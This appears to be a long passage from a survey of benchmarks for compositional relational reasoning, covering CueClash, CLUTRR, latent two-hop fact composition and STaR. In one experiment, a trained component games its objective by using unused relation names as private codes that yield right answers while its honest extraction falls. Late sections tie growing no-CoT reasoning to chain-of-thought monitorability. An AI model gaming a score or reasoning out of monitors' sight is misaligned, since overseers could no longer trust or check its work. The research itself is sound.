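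For each relation, a cue in the flat picture usually gives the right answer in ordinary scenes. For example, an object that looks narrower than a gap will usually fit through it. But a cube close to the camera can look wider than a distant gap and still fit. Dan balanced the statements so that the cue is right for exactly half of them, so a model that relied on it alone would score 50%.

The table shows accuracy in per cent on 600 statements of medium difficulty, with the models set to low reasoning effort. In the last two columns, the models received the objects' coordinates and sizes instead of the picture, and in the final column they also received an exact definition of each relation.

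| Model | Picture, cue right | Picture, cue wrong | Coordinates | Coordinates and definitions |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Claude Opus 5.5 | 96 | 75 | 96 | 99 |
| GPT-5.5 | 96 | 61 | 92 | 100 |
| Gemini 3.6 Flash | 94 | 69 | 93 | 99.5 |

When given the layout and the definitions, the models made almost no errors, so their main difficulty was getting the layout from the picture. With coordinates alone, they still made some errors because Dan counts an object as "between" two others only if it lies almost exactly on the line joining them, while the models used the word more loosely, as many people would.

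These near-perfect scores do not show whether the models could answer CLOSURE's questions. A CueClash statement contains a single relation, whereas a CLOSURE question requires a model to find an object through one relation and then use that object in another step.

The low scores on misleading pictures also need careful interpretation. For the "touching" statements, the cue was wrong only when another object hid the place where two objects might touch, and a person could easily get these wrong too. The statements about whether an object fits through a gap don't have this problem, and they produced the largest differences. When the cue was wrong, GPT-5.5 got only 33% of them right, which is worse than guessing. High reasoning effort raised this to 57%.

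Dan also had the models draw a map of each scene from above. All three tended to keep the objects in the right order from front to back but place them too close together in depth. On the medium scenes, the typical depth in GPT-5.5's maps was 61% of what it should have been relative to the width, the same figure as copying the objects' positions straight from the picture. Claude Opus 5.5 corrected more of the distortion and reached 83%.

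## CLUTRR: inferring kinship from chains of stated relations

Sinha, Sodhani and colleagues (2019) introduced CLUTRR, short for Compositional Language Understanding and Text-based Relational Reasoning, which applies CLEVR's approach to text. A program generates a family, a short story states some of the relations in it, and a model has to infer one that the story leaves out. The model itself has to apply the rule that a father's father is a grandfather, whereas in CFQ a database works out the answer to a chained question. The story contains every fact about the people that the model needs, so none has to come from the model's weights.

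### From a family tree to a story

The program makes each problem in four steps:

1. It generates a random family of parents, children and married couples. It then applies 16 kinship rules over and over to fill in the other relations, such as grandparents and uncles.
2. It picks two people. The relation between them is the answer.
3. It works backwards from the answer. It replaces the relation with two others that imply it, then replaces one of those in the same way, until it has as many facts as the problem needs.
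4. It turns the facts into a story by joining short passages written by crowd workers.

The workers wrote 6,016 passages, each covering one, two or three facts. Names come from a list of 300 and change from story to story, so they provide no clues to the answer. Each question is a pair of names, and the model chooses their relation from a fixed list.

In one of the stories, Frank goes to the park with his father Brett and phones his brother Boyd, who goes to a baseball game with his son Jim. How are Brett and Jim related?

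1. The story says that Brett is Frank's father. The chain starts from Brett, so this relation has to be turned round: Frank is Brett's child.
2. Boyd is Frank's brother. A child's sibling is also one's child, so Boyd is Brett's child.
3. Jim is Boyd's son. A child's child is a grandchild, so Jim is Brett's grandchild.
4. Jim is male, so he is Brett's grandson.

The order of the steps matters. A solver that starts at the other end finds that Jim is Frank's nephew, but then cannot continue because none of the 16 rules covers a child's nephew.

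### New wording, new combinations and longer chains

Sinha and colleagues included every two-step rule in the training data. They kept 20% of the passages for the test, so that its wording was new. To test systematicity, they also withheld 10% of the possible combinations of three or more facts. To test productivity, they trained models on chains of 2 and 3 hops, or of 2 to 4, and tested them on chains of up to 10.

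Most of the models took the story as text. These included two versions of BERT, a pretrained transformer from 2018, one of which had a trainable LSTM on top. For comparison, a graph attention network received the facts as a labelled graph instead of text, with people as nodes and relations as links.

The table shows accuracy in per cent after training on plain stories of 2 and 3 hops. The test stories have the same lengths, and those in the last three columns also contain facts the model does not need.

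| Model | Plain stories | A second route | A dead end | Unconnected people |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Graph network | 100 | 24 | 51 | 80 |
| BERT with LSTM | 67 | 66 | 55 | 50 |
| MAC | 63 | 71 | 69 | 59 |
| LSTM with attention | 58 | 76 | 70 | 49 |
| Relation network | 49 | 58 | 59 | 50 |
| BERT | 37 | 28 | 24 | 24 |

BERT's low score says little about pretraining, because Sinha and colleagues left its weights unchanged and trained only a small classifier on its output.

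Every model got worse on longer chains, including the graph network. *Improved Logical Reasoning of Language Models via Differentiable Symbolic Programming* (Zhang, Huang and colleagues, 2023) reports a score of 39% for a graph network trained on chains of 2 and 3 hops and tested on chains of 4 to 10. The network's perfect score on short chains therefore did not mean that it had learned rules it could apply repeatedly.

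### How much of the gap was reading

Sinha and colleagues ran a control to find out why the text models did so much worse than the graph network. They built the training and test stories from the same fifth of the passage collection, but the rule combinations in the test were still new. All the text models came close to the graph network, so much of the original gap came from reading unfamiliar passages, not from combining relations. However, the control both removed new wording from the test and reduced the variety of wording, so it can't separate the effects of the two changes.

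Simple template sentences had a similar effect. Across 12 combinations of training and test stories with unneeded facts, the LSTM with attention averaged 47% on the crowd workers' passages and 83% on templates, compared with 82% for the graph network. But the graph network did badly on long chains, so matching it there is a modest achievement.

### Unneeded facts and human readers

The graph network's worst result came from facts that open a second route between the two people. These facts are true and consistent with the answer, yet accuracy fell from 100% to 24%. In the plain training stories the facts form a single chain, while a second route closes the chain into a loop. The network had apparently learned a method that worked only without loops. When Sinha and colleagues included such stories in training, it scored 98%. (The second route is never necessary in CLUTRR, whereas some newer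 datasets contain problems that can be solved only by combining several paths.)

Several text models improved when the stories contained unneeded facts. The LSTM with attention rose from 58% to 76% when those facts gave a second route to the answer. Sinha and colleagues suggest that the additional sentences reveal people's genders, which narrows the choice between, for example, "grandson" and "granddaughter". If so, part of the score comes from gender cues rather than from following the chain.

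People also find the task hard when they hurry. Crowd workers, who averaged 83 seconds per problem, got 85% right at 2 hops, 77% at 3, 48% at 4 and 41% at 6. Experts with pen, paper and unlimited time took about six minutes and got everything right. The crowd workers presumably understood family relations, so falling accuracy on longer chains does not by itself show that a learner lacks the rules.

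### Proving the answer backwards

Models with the general form of a kinship rule built in handle long chains much better. One example is the Conditional Theorem Prover, which Minervini, Riedel and colleagues (2020) presented in *Learning Reasoning Strategies in End-to-End Differentiable Proving*. It starts from a possible answer and looks for facts that prove it. To check whether Jim is Brett's grandchild, a trained prover could proceed as follows:

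1. A small network takes the relation "grandchild" and produces two subgoals: Brett has a child Z, and Z has a child Jim.
2. The second subgoal matches the fact that Jim is Boyd's child, so Z is Boyd.
3. No fact says that Boyd is Brett's child. The prover therefore breaks this subgoal down too: Brett has a child W, and W has a sibling Boyd.
4. Both parts match known facts if W is Frank, which completes the proof.

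The prover represents relations as vectors and allows approximate matches, so ordinary training can adjust it. Each proof gets the score of its weakest match, and each candidate answer gets the score of its best proof. An earlier design tried every rule at every step, which was too slow for large sets of rules, so the small networks propose only a few.

A longer chain requires more rounds of the same procedure but no new rules. Zhang and colleagues report that the prover scored 95.6% on chains of 4 to 10 hops after training on chains of 2 and 3 hops.

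This model gets a lot of help that a language model does not. Its input is a labelled graph with nine gender-neutral relations, so it doesn't have to read a story or work out who is male. Its designers also fixed the form of every rule (X to Z, then Z to Y) and the method of applying rules repeatedly. It still has to learn which relations go together in a rule, and Minervini and colleagues could extract correct rules from the trained model, such as that a spouse's child is one's own child. In their experiments, an ordinary LSTM given the same graph as a list of facts also did surprisingly well on long chains, so a built-in rule format helps but may not be essential.

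### Adding a reader to the solver

Minervini and colleagues left open how to apply their prover to text. Zhang and colleagues built DSR-LM, which uses a pretrained language model, RoBERTa, to extract relations from the story and a symbolic program to combine them. DSR-LM learns both the extraction and the rules from final answers.

Mohsenvand (2026), in *Attention at Absolute Zero*, took a similar approach with a new kind of attention layer. The layer keeps a record of the possible relations between every pair of people and updates each record using the pair's relations to every other person. Qwen2.5-7B processes the text, with its weights fixed.

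The table shows these systems' percentage accuracy with graphs and with stories as input. The first three graph scores cover chains of 4 to 10 hops, and all other scores cover 2 to 10 hops.

| System | Hops in training | From graphs | From stories |
|---|---|---|---|
| Graph network | 2–3 | 39.1 | – |
| Conditional Theorem Prover | 2–3 | 95.6 | – |
| DSR-LM | 2–3 | 98.8 | 61.0 |
| Mohsenvand's layer with Qwen2.5-7B | 2–4 | 99.1 | 64.6 |

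Both systems lose more than a third of their accuracy when they have to extract the relations from text. Better rules would hardly help, since replacing DSR-LM's learned rules with 92 handwritten ones raised its score by only 0.4 points. DSR-LM extracted 85% of individual relations correctly. One error was reading "Christopher and Guillermina are having a father-daughter dance" as describing a married couple. If every such error spoiled the answer, the system would get only about 20% of 10-hop stories right (0.85¹⁰).

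Given graphs as input, Mohsenvand's layer learned exactly the 62 rules that the benchmark uses and solved all 826 stories of 5 to 10 hops. It failed only on nine shorter stories, for which CLUTRR's own rules give two different answers. Mohsenvand had tested four earlier versions on the same stories. Some had learned extra, wrong rules, and the worst scored 6.7%, so the design did not guarantee success.

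In the experiments on text, Mohsenvand trained a small component between the language model and the layer, using only the final answers as the training signal. Accuracy on the stories rose from 56.5% to 64.6%, but the share of stated relations that the system named correctly fell from 89% to below 80%. The component had begun to take a shortcut, using relation names that occur in none of the stories as private codes, which the rule table then turned into right answers.

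### Language models from GPT-3 to GPT-5.4

Early large language models did poorly on CLUTRR. Zhang and colleagues measured GPT-3's accuracy at 28.6% without examples and 25.6% with a chain of thought. *Making Large Language Models Better Reasoners with Step-Aware Verifier* (2022) reports that very large models did not exceed 50% until the researchers listed the possible answers.

Some of the errors arose because CLUTRR simplifies families. It treats a spouse's child as always one's own child and a parent's child as always a full sibling. GPT-3 often answered "stepdaughter" or "stepmother" where the key had "daughter" or "mother", so a model can lose marks for allowing for real family relationships that CLUTRR leaves out. *Less but Sufficient* (2026) identifies 2,307 questions that avoid the four combinations for which step-relatives or in-laws could change the answer. Only 330 of them also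 avoid inferring siblings from a shared parent, an inference that could be wrong for half-siblings, and all 330 have just two facts.

In *Large Language Models can Learn Rules*, Zhu, Xue and colleagues (2023) gave the models a plain list of relations, so they did not have to extract the relations from a story. With five worked examples and a chain of thought, GPT-4 averaged 50.6% accuracy over chains of 2 to 10 hops and GPT-3.5 averaged 21.2%. A specialised transformer, trained from scratch on chains of 2 and 3 hops, averaged 71.8%, but its accuracy fell from 100% at 2 hops to 36% at 10.

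The researchers attributed 65% of the errors in the chains of thought to wrong rules. They therefore had each model write out the rules it used on 2,000 training problems, kept those that often accompanied correct answers, and put them in the prompt. GPT-4's accuracy rose to 64.3% and GPT-3.5's to 37.6%. With GPT-4's rules, GPT-3.5 reached 48.4%. The models could apply many rules that they did not reliably produce on their own. With only 200 test problems, scores for individual chain lengths are too noisy to interpret.

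By 2026 the strongest models in such tests rarely got the kinship rules wrong. *Reason Popper-ly* (Chen and Ma, 2026) tested five language models on CLUTRR's stories in three ways. In the first, the model wrote an ordinary chain of thought. In the second, it only extracted the facts, and a program combined them. In the third, a program checked each step of the model's chain of thought against a table of kinship rules, corrected any wrong step, and had the model continue from there. The table shows accuracy in per cent by number of hops.

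| Model and method | 2–3 | 4–5 | 6–7 | 8–10 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-5.4, chain of thought | 89 | 78 | 68 | 60 |
| GPT-5.4, program combines facts | 93 | 80 | 72 | 70 |
| GPT-5.4, steps corrected | 93 | 85 | 80 | 75 |
| Claude Sonnet 4.6, chain of thought | 87 | 74 | 65 | 57 |
| Claude Sonnet 4.6, steps corrected | 90 | 80 | 73 | 71 |
| Qwen-3.5 4B, chain of thought | 57 | 44 | 26 | 19 |
| Qwen-3.5 4B, steps corrected | 73 | 73 | 67 | 62 |

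GPT-5.4's chain-of-thought accuracy declines steadily as chains get longer. A chain of n hops takes n − 1 combining steps, and the scores in all four columns match a success rate of about 93% per step. Unlike on SCAN's length split, accuracy does not drop suddenly at an unfamiliar length. The pattern fits a model that has learned the rules and occasionally misapplies them, although a steady rate of misreading would produce the same result.

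The kinds of error support the first explanation to some extent. A wrong rule accounted for 43% to 49% of the faulty steps in the small models, 16% in GPT-5.4 and 4% in Claude Sonnet 4.6. About three-quarters of the larger models' faulty steps came from failing to reverse a relation. In the story of Brett and Jim, a model making this error would start from Brett with "father" instead of "child". The next relation is "brother", and a father's brother is an uncle, so the model would conclude that Boyd is Brett's uncle.

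GPT-5.4 reached only 70% on the longest chains even when a program combined all the relations, so errors in reading the stories still contribute to failures. Part of the gain from corrected steps may come from matching CLUTRR's conventions, because Chen and Ma used the benchmark's own rules to complete their rule table.

Mohsenvand quotes a score of 73.2% across all chain lengths for GPT-5 when asked directly. The figure comes from work on Path-of-Thoughts, a method that Zhang, Alomrani and colleagues (2024) introduced in *Extracting and Following Paths for Robust Relational Reasoning with Large Language Models*. A language model turns the story into a graph. A program then finds every route between the two people, and the system reasons about each route separately, so one misread relation does not necessarily affect every route. With GPT-4o building the graph and handwritten rules, the method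 scored 67.7%, lower than GPT-5 scored without it.

Another of Mohsenvand's experiments shows that reading errors cannot explain every failure. The texts consisted of simple sentences such as "Maria Lopez is the mother of Tom Baker", and the question was whether one person was another's ancestor. Qwen2.5-7B read 24,190 of 24,192 test sentences correctly, but when it answered the questions by itself, it did no better than guessing once a text had 64 statements.

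The attention layer, using the same model's readings, answered every test question correctly on texts of up to 1,000 statements, after training on texts of at most 16. Mohsenvand also proved that the trained layer is right for texts of any length, provided that its input is correct and nobody is their own ancestor. The proof was possible because the layer's behaviour reduces to a finite table that a program can check completely. It rules out a shortcut that fails on longer chains, which test scores alone could not do.

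### A family task without counting shortcuts

A task built from chains of relations can easily allow shortcuts. If every link is "parent", for example, a model can find the answer by counting the links, without checking who is related to whom. Chen (2026), in *Thinking Deeper, Not Longer*, built a task inspired by CLUTRR that blocks several such shortcuts.

The model reads shuffled sentences like "Alice is the parent of Bob", some of them irrelevant, then accepts or rejects a proposed relation between two people. The relations follow simple arithmetic instead of real kinship. Each parent step counts as +1 and each child step as −1. A total of 0 means "sibling" and 2 means "grandparent".

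Shuffling the sentences makes their position useless, and the irrelevant sentences prevent a model from using the length of the text. Each chain goes first one way through the generations and then the other, so counting relation words doesn't give the net difference in generations. But a chain with an even number of steps always gives an even difference, so a model could still reject any odd relation without following the chain. Chen therefore added wrong answers that matched the right answer in being even or odd, such as "grandparent" for "sibling".

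Chen's network applies a single transformer block repeatedly, as the Universal Transformer does, and the experimenter can increase the number of repetitions after training. Chen trained it on chains of 2 to 5 hops with up to 12 repetitions. On 5-hop chains, accuracy rose from 69.8% with one repetition to 81.7% with 12. Accuracy was still above 66% on chains of 6 and 7 hops, but at 9 hops it was close to the 50% expected from guessing. Using more than 12 repetitions made no difference. An ordinary transformer with more than four times as many weights scored at most two points higher on the longer chains.

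The same design did much better at deciding whether a path connects two points in a graph, where Chen let attention pass only along the graph's links. After training on paths of up to 5 links, the network was perfect on paths of 8 links with at least 8 repetitions, but with 7 its accuracy fell to chance. As on CLUTRR, the network could follow a chain much further when the input already marked which facts were connected.

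This graph task also exposed a shortcut directly. Chen trained some networks to give the right answer after every repetition, and others only after the last. Information can travel just one link per repetition, so after one repetition no network can determine whether a path of 12 links exists. Yet networks trained on every repetition got 65% to 69% of these cases right. They must have used some statistical cue, perhaps how many links a point has. Even with enough repetitions to follow a path of 10 links, they scored only about 50%, while networks trained on the final answer alone scored 84%.

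## Combining two memorised facts in one step

A CLUTRR story states every relation the model needs. Most of what a language model can report about the world comes from its weights instead, and it may have learned two related facts from unrelated texts. To chain such facts, the model has to both retrieve and combine them. If it must answer without a chain of thought, it has to do this inside the network, which researchers call latent or implicit reasoning.

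### The compositionality gap

Balesni, Korbak and Evans (2024), in *Lessons from Studying Two-Hop Latent Reasoning*, give the example "Who is the spouse of the performer of Imagine?" The first hop leads from the song to John Lennon and the second from Lennon to Yoko Ono. Lennon is the bridge entity, which links the two facts but appears in neither the question nor the answer. A proper test asks three questions:

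1. Who performed "Imagine"?
2. Who is John Lennon's spouse?
3. Who is the spouse of the performer of "Imagine"?

A wrong answer to the third question says nothing about composition if the model also gets one of the first two wrong. In 2022, Press and colleagues therefore proposed the compositionality gap, which is the share of combined questions a model misses among those whose two facts it knows. Suppose a model faces 1,000 such sets of questions. It knows both facts in 600 of them, and in 240 of those 600 it also answers the combined question. The gap is

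(600 − 240) / 600 = 60%

*How Do Language Models Compose Functions?* (2025) words its definition of the gap as a share of all examples, which would give 36% here. By that definition, a model can have a small gap simply because it knows few facts.

Press and colleagues tested GPT-3 models with questions about celebrities and encyclopedic facts. According to *Grokked Transformers are Implicit Reasoners* (Wang, Yue and colleagues, 2024), they found a considerable gap between recalling individual facts and combining them, and the gap did not shrink as models grew. A 2025 study also found a gap in newer models, including Llama 3 and OLMo 2. Its tasks went beyond trivia, and one asked for the Spanish translation of a word's opposite.

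### Associations that look like composition

A small gap does not prove that a model composes facts. Many web pages mention "Imagine", Lennon and Ono together, so a model can learn to associate the song directly with Ono. In *Do Large Language Models Perform Latent Multi-Hop Reasoning without Exploiting Shortcuts?*, Yang, Kassner and colleagues discuss the question of which country hosted the Summer Olympics in the year Scarlett Johansson was born. A model may have seen her name and "United States" in the same texts, or it may guess the United States because that is often the right answer. The researchers therefore excluded questions whose first entity and answer might have appeared together in the training data.

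Balesni and colleagues conclude from this line of work that memorised answers can explain most, but not all, of the success on natural questions. They add that nobody can reliably search a whole pretraining corpus for such overlaps. Composition and association can also coexist in one model. Balesni and colleagues cite an analysis of Claude 3.5 Haiku, a 2024 Anthropic model, that found both an internal route through the bridge entity and a direct shortcut.

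### A world of 2,000 invented entities

Wang and colleagues invented all the facts and used an eight-layer transformer with no pretraining, so they knew everything the model had seen. In their main experiment, 2,000 entities had 20 facts each, and every fact linked an entity to another by one of 200 relations.

The network trained on all 40,000 single facts. For 95% of them, it also trained on some of the two-hop facts that follow from combining them. The other 5% appeared only as single facts. The easier test of systematicity uses new combinations of facts that the network has seen in other combinations, and the harder one uses combinations of facts that it has seen only individually.

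After about 14,000 training steps, the network had fitted its training data almost perfectly, but its accuracy on the easier test had not risen above 9.2%. Wang and colleagues kept training, and after about 50 times as many steps, accuracy on this test was nearly perfect. Generalisation that appears long after a network has memorised its training data is called grokking. Stopping early would have hidden the ability, as it did for transformers on COGS. On the harder test, however, accuracy was still zero after two million steps.

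The network generalised much sooner when training covered more of the possible combinations. In this run, training included 7.2 combined facts for each individual fact in the 95% group. Each of those individual facts can be followed by about 19 others from the group, so training covered roughly 38% of the possible combinations. With 18 combined facts per individual fact, or about 95% of the possible combinations, the network got 96.7% of the remaining ones right before it had finished fitting the training data. Adding more entities at the same ratio did not help, and neither more data nor a larger network changed the result on the harder test.

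Wang and colleagues then tried a task that also needs two facts but doesn't chain them. The network learned the values of 20 attributes for 1,000 entities and had to compare two entities, for example to decide which was younger. It again generalised only after very long training, but this time it generalised to facts that had never appeared in a training comparison.

### Why the order of layers matters

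The difference between the two tasks seems to come from where the network stores its facts. Wang and colleagues traced this by replacing parts of the network's internal state with the corresponding parts from a different question and checking whether the output changed. Take one of their examples, "Barack's wife was born in". After long training, the network handles such a question in three steps:

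1. The lower layers retrieve the first fact, that Barack's wife is Michelle.
2. They also pass the second relation, "born in", up to the higher layers.
3. The higher layers retrieve the second fact, that Michelle was born in 1964.

Information in a standard transformer moves only upwards through the layers. By the time the network has identified Michelle, the lower layers have already run, so her birth year has to be available in the higher layers. Training on single facts does not push the network to store it there. Only facts that served as the second hop in some training combination get a second copy in the higher layers. In the harder test, Wang and colleagues found that the network still identified the bridge entity correctly, and only the second lookup failed.

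A comparison needs only one copy of each fact, because the network can look up both ages in parallel in the lower layers and compare them in the higher layers.

This also suggests why long training helps. A network that memorises everything in the main experiment has to store about 274,000 combined facts in addition to the single ones, while a network that composes needs at most two copies of the 40,000 single facts. The training method penalises large weights, which in the long run favours the solution that stores fewer facts. When Wang and colleagues strengthened the penalty, the network generalised sooner.

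The network thus falls between a memoriser and the rule learner described in the first section. It has learned to chain facts, but only those that training has stored in the right place.

One possible remedy is to use the same weights in several layers, as the Universal Transformer does, so that a fact learned once is available in each of them. Wang and colleagues found that a version of this improved accuracy on the harder test. *Is Grokking Worthwhile?* (2026) tested a newer weight-sharing network and found that it was less able to compose new facts than expected. It also found that on familiar kinds of data, the network used the same internal route before and after grokking. On this account, long training mostly connects memorised facts to a route that already exists, whereas Wang and colleagues saw the second half of the route form gradually.

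Storing facts in the weights can also be an advantage. In a harder version of the comparison task, the answer followed only from a chain of other comparisons. A network trained on the facts for a very long time scored 99.3%. GPT-4-Turbo and Gemini 1.5 Pro, which received thousands of facts in the prompt, scored between 11% and 37%, compared with 33% for guessing. Asking Gemini to write out its reasoning lowered its score, mostly because it then concluded that the question had no definite answer.

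### Invented facts in pretrained models

A small network trained on bare symbols may not behave like a large language model, so Balesni and colleagues fine-tuned four pretrained models, including Llama 3 8B and GPT-4o, on invented facts in ordinary English. In one example, Russ is married to Hay, and Hay was born in a city called Showing. The question that combines these facts is "In which city was Russ's spouse born?"

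Of the 693 such sets, 450 had their combined question in the training data, both with and without written steps. For the other 243, training included only the two single facts, in separate documents, and the researchers used the combined questions from these sets to test the models. The models recalled the single facts and did well on the combined questions when they could write out the steps. When they had to answer immediately, all four performed at chance. The two models whose probabilities the researchers could inspect gave the correct cities no higher probability than cities shuffled at random among the questions.

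The 243 sets resemble the 5% group in the experiment by Wang and colleagues, because training never combined those facts with anything. Even the other 450 sets gave the models little practice at combining facts, with one combined fact for every two single ones. The failure is therefore expected, given the results of the earlier experiment.

The order of layers can't be the whole explanation, though. If a model scattered its facts evenly over the layers, about half the pairs would be in the right order by luck, and accuracy should be about 50%. Balesni and colleagues also forced the order by training the first facts into the lower layers of Llama and the second facts into layers above them, but accuracy on the combined questions stayed close to chance. Training in stages also made the model worse at recalling single facts, so the test is slightly confounded.

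The paper hypothesises that the two lookups don't fit together. When the model learns that Russ's spouse is Hay, "Hay" is an output, but when it learns that Hay was born in Showing, "Hay" is an input. The internal pattern that makes the model produce "Hay" may differ from the pattern that makes it retrieve facts about Hay. An extra training signal that pushed Llama to form an internal representation of the bridge entity (Hay in this example) worked on the training questions but not on new ones.

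### When the models succeeded

One of three changes to the experiment that brought the models above chance without written steps was to put both facts in the same training document. This weakens the result as evidence of composition, because the model can then learn a direct association between Russ and Showing, just as it can between "Imagine" and Yoko Ono.

The order of the facts within a document matters because of the reversal curse. A model trained on "Russ's spouse is Hay" often can't name Hay's spouse, because it has learned to go from the first name to the second but not back. Balesni and colleagues therefore always put the facts in the order the question uses them. Other researchers have found the same one-way learning in models pretrained on natural text, so it isn't specific to fine-tuning.

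The second successful change was to state the two facts in the prompt, mixed with ten irrelevant sets of facts. The model then did not have to retrieve anything from its weights.

The third change gives the best evidence of real composition. The researchers fine-tuned Llama on facts that link invented people to real things, such as that Nadia Hassan-Virtanen's favourite programming language is Scala. They then asked about properties of the real things, such as who created her favourite language. No text in the pretraining data could have linked her to Scala's creator, Martin Odersky. Over 17 sets of facts, the model knew more than 99% of the invented facts and about 65% of the real ones, and it answered roughly 20% of the combined questions correctly. Even if every correct answer came from a question whose two facts it knew, the compositionality gap was about 70%.

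Balesni and colleagues were surprised that one natural fact made such a difference and did not explain why. The layer-order account offers a possible reason. Pretraining text uses a fact about Scala in many contexts, including as the second step in a chain of reasoning, so the model may have stored it where a second lookup can find it. An invented fact appears only in fine-tuning, without that range of contexts.

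### How writing the bridge entity helps

A chain of thought removes most of these obstacles. Once the model has written "The performer of Imagine is John Lennon", the name is part of the input. The next lookup starts again from the lowest layer, so one copy of each fact is enough, wherever it is stored. The name is also in the form the model has learned to use as input, which removes the mismatch that Balesni and colleagues suspect. In *Physics of Language Models*, Allen-Zhu (2025) describes the effect more generally as turning reasoning over stored knowledge into easier reasoning over text in the prompt.

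Language models can struggle to combine two facts without writing out the intermediate step, even when both facts are in the prompt. Allen-Zhu trained 64 models from scratch, with 1.3 to 8 billion weights, each on at least a trillion tokens (words or pieces of words). In one test, the prompt gave the birth years of three people and stated that each of three others was born in the same year as one of them. For example, it might state that Ann was born in 1987 and that Bob shares her birth year, and the models had to supply Bob's year. They could repeat a directly stated birth year almost without error, but on the two-hop question nearly all of them stayed within five percentage points of the 33% expected from guessing. Only the largest transformers did better, at about 50%, and most of that advantage disappeared when Allen-Zhu added 500 tokens of unrelated text.

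These were base models, tested after pretraining alone. Allen-Zhu argues that later training tends to sharpen existing skills more than it adds missing ones, and therefore recommends including simple two-hop examples early in pretraining. Larger commercial models have largely overcome this difficulty. Ryan Greenblatt gave Claude Opus 4.5 a table of all the possible facts for each hop. When the prompt repeated the problem and the tables, the model correctly answered all the two-hop and three-hop questions and more than 75% of the four-hop ones without writing out any steps.

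### Unwritten reasoning in 2025 and 2026

The same study, Greenblatt's *Recent LLMs can do 2-hop and 3-hop latent no-CoT reasoning* (2026), shows how far the older failure on memorised facts has shrunk. A typical question is which element has an atomic number equal to the age at which Nikola Tesla died. Tesla died at 86, so the answer is radon. Few texts are likely to mention Tesla and radon together. Greenblatt also chose questions with so many possible answers that always giving the most common one would score below 5%, and he left out phrases like "the 17th US president", which a model may treat as another name for Andrew Johnson.

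GPT-4, released in 2023, correctly answered 9.7% of the two-hop questions and 3.9% of the three-hop ones. The table gives accuracy in per cent for two models from 2025. "Filler" means that the prompt ended with the numbers from 1 to 300, which contain no information about the answer.

| Model | Two hops | Two hops, filler | Three hops | Three hops, filler |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Gemini 3 Pro | 46 | 60 | 18 | 34 |
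| Claude Opus 4 | 17 | 31 | 5 | 7 |

Every model scored at or near chance on four-hop questions. The Gemini scores may be inaccurate because users can't switch off that model's reasoning. Greenblatt had to suppress it with a special prompt and counted any answer with visible reasoning as wrong, but some hidden reasoning may have gone unreported.

Filler helps, which is surprising because extra tokens give a transformer more positions at which to compute but no more layers, so it cannot use them to carry out a longer sequence of steps. The extra positions may give the model more chances to retrieve both facts in time to combine them.

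The models were also better at adding facts together than at chaining them, which fits the difference between comparison and composition in the invented world. In 2023, the researcher Leo Gao predicted that language models would still struggle to combine facts without written steps. One of his test questions was to find the sum of uranium's atomic number and Euler's age at death. Claude Opus 4.5 and Gemini 3 Pro both got it right in all 128 attempts. Another was to name the element whose atomic number is Euler's age at death plus the number of faces on a cube, which requires looking up one more fact after the sum. Gemini answered it correctly 80% of the time with filler, and Opus 4.5 never did.

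The progress extends beyond chains of facts. Redwood Research's *Estimating No-CoT Task-Completion Time Horizons of Frontier AI Models* uses 43 benchmarks to relate models' success rates to the time people need for the same questions. Without written reasoning, GPT-5.5 correctly answers about half of the questions that take people about three minutes. The human time at which models reach this 50% success rate has doubled roughly every year since 2019. Since GPT-4, it has grown about twice as fast for models that can write out their reasoning.

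Better pretraining seems to be one cause. OpenAI's *What affects chain-of-thought monitorability across the model lifecycle?* (2026) reports that unwritten reasoning improves as a base model's perplexity falls, and that some architectural changes also improve it. Perplexity measures how poorly a model predicts the next token. Zvi Mowshowitz's *OpenAI Shares Perplexity As Measure of Intelligence* (2026) notes that, by this measure, OpenAI's base models changed little between GPT-4 and GPT-5.2 but have improved markedly since GPT-5.3. Greenblatt's tests came before that improvement, so his scores probably understate what the strongest models can do now.

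In *Hillclimbing perplexity is bad for chain-of-thought monitorability*, draganover (2026) writes that OpenAI's GPT-6 Astra is reportedly a looped transformer, which sends information through the same layers more than once. A fact stored in a low layer would then be available again on the next pass, much as in the weight-sharing networks of Wang and colleagues. If the layer-order explanation is right, a looped model should therefore do better at combining facts that its training never combined. Invented facts like those about Russ and Hay could test this, but questions about Tesla and radon can't, because nobody knows which real facts the pretraining text has already combined.

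## Pretrained and reasoning models on newly generated relational problems

Unlike the researchers who invented facts about Russ and Hay, those who test pretrained models rarely know which combinations the models have never seen. They therefore generate new problems, state every necessary fact in the prompt, and make the problems larger or more complicated until the models fail.

### What a new problem rules out

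A model cannot have memorised the answer to a newly generated problem, but its training data may contain problems with the same pattern, and testers cannot claim that the new problem is longer than any of them. The score therefore measures how well the model does the task, but not how far it has generalised from its training data.

The rules behind newly generated problems may also appear in a model's training data. *QSTRBench* (Cohn and Blackwell, 2026) tested 32 language models on 1,806 questions about formal systems for describing space and time. Most of the questions ask what follows from two relations, for example how x and z can be related if x lies inside y and y overlaps z. Researchers published tables of such answers decades ago. GPT-3.5 Turbo, from January 2024, scored 6%, while GPT-5.2, from December 2025, scored 92% with high reasoning effort. These scores alone don't show whether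 the improvement came from better reasoning or better recall.

Since testers cannot withhold combinations from pretrained models, they usually vary difficulty instead, most often by adding steps. *Project Auto-World* (2026) argues that nobody knows in advance what makes a relational problem hard for a given model, so good scores on long problems can hide other weaknesses. Its experiments use Edge Transformers, specialised networks with known training data. Five programs, written with the help of Claude Opus 4.6, generated small problems from the same family rules in different ways. Networks trained on one program's problems solved 92% to 99% of new problems from that program, but only 1% to 59% of problems from the others. New problems are therefore a weak test if they all come from one generator whose problems resemble the training data.

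The newest models in the spatial and algebraic tests below date from late 2025, so the scores do not cover the strongest models at the end of 2026.

### STaR: combining several paths

Each rule in CLUTRR has a single conclusion, but spatial rules often allow several. If region A touches region B, and B partly overlaps region C, then A may be separate from C, touch it, partly overlap it or lie inside it. Logicians call such a rule disjunctive, because its conclusion joins alternatives with "or".

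Khalid, Nourollah and Schockaert (2025), in *Large Language and Reasoning Models are Shallow Disjunctive Reasoners*, tested language models on STaR, a collection of generated problems with disjunctive rules. Some problems use the Region Connection Calculus (RCC-8), which has eight relations. Two regions can be separate, touch, partly overlap or be equal, or either can lie inside the other, with or without touching its edge. The rest use 13 relations between periods of time, such as "before" and "during".

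Suppose a forest borders a village, and the village lies inside North County, away from the county's edge. The forest also partly overlaps South County, which borders North County. How is the forest related to North County?

1. The path through the village shows that some of the forest is in North County, because all the land next to the village is. The forest either partly overlaps North County or lies inside it, with or without touching its edge. That leaves three relations.
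2. The path through South County shows that some of the forest is outside North County. The forest may be separate from North County, touch it, partly overlap it or contain it, again with or without touching edges. That leaves five relations.
3. Only "partly overlaps" is on both lists, so it is the answer.

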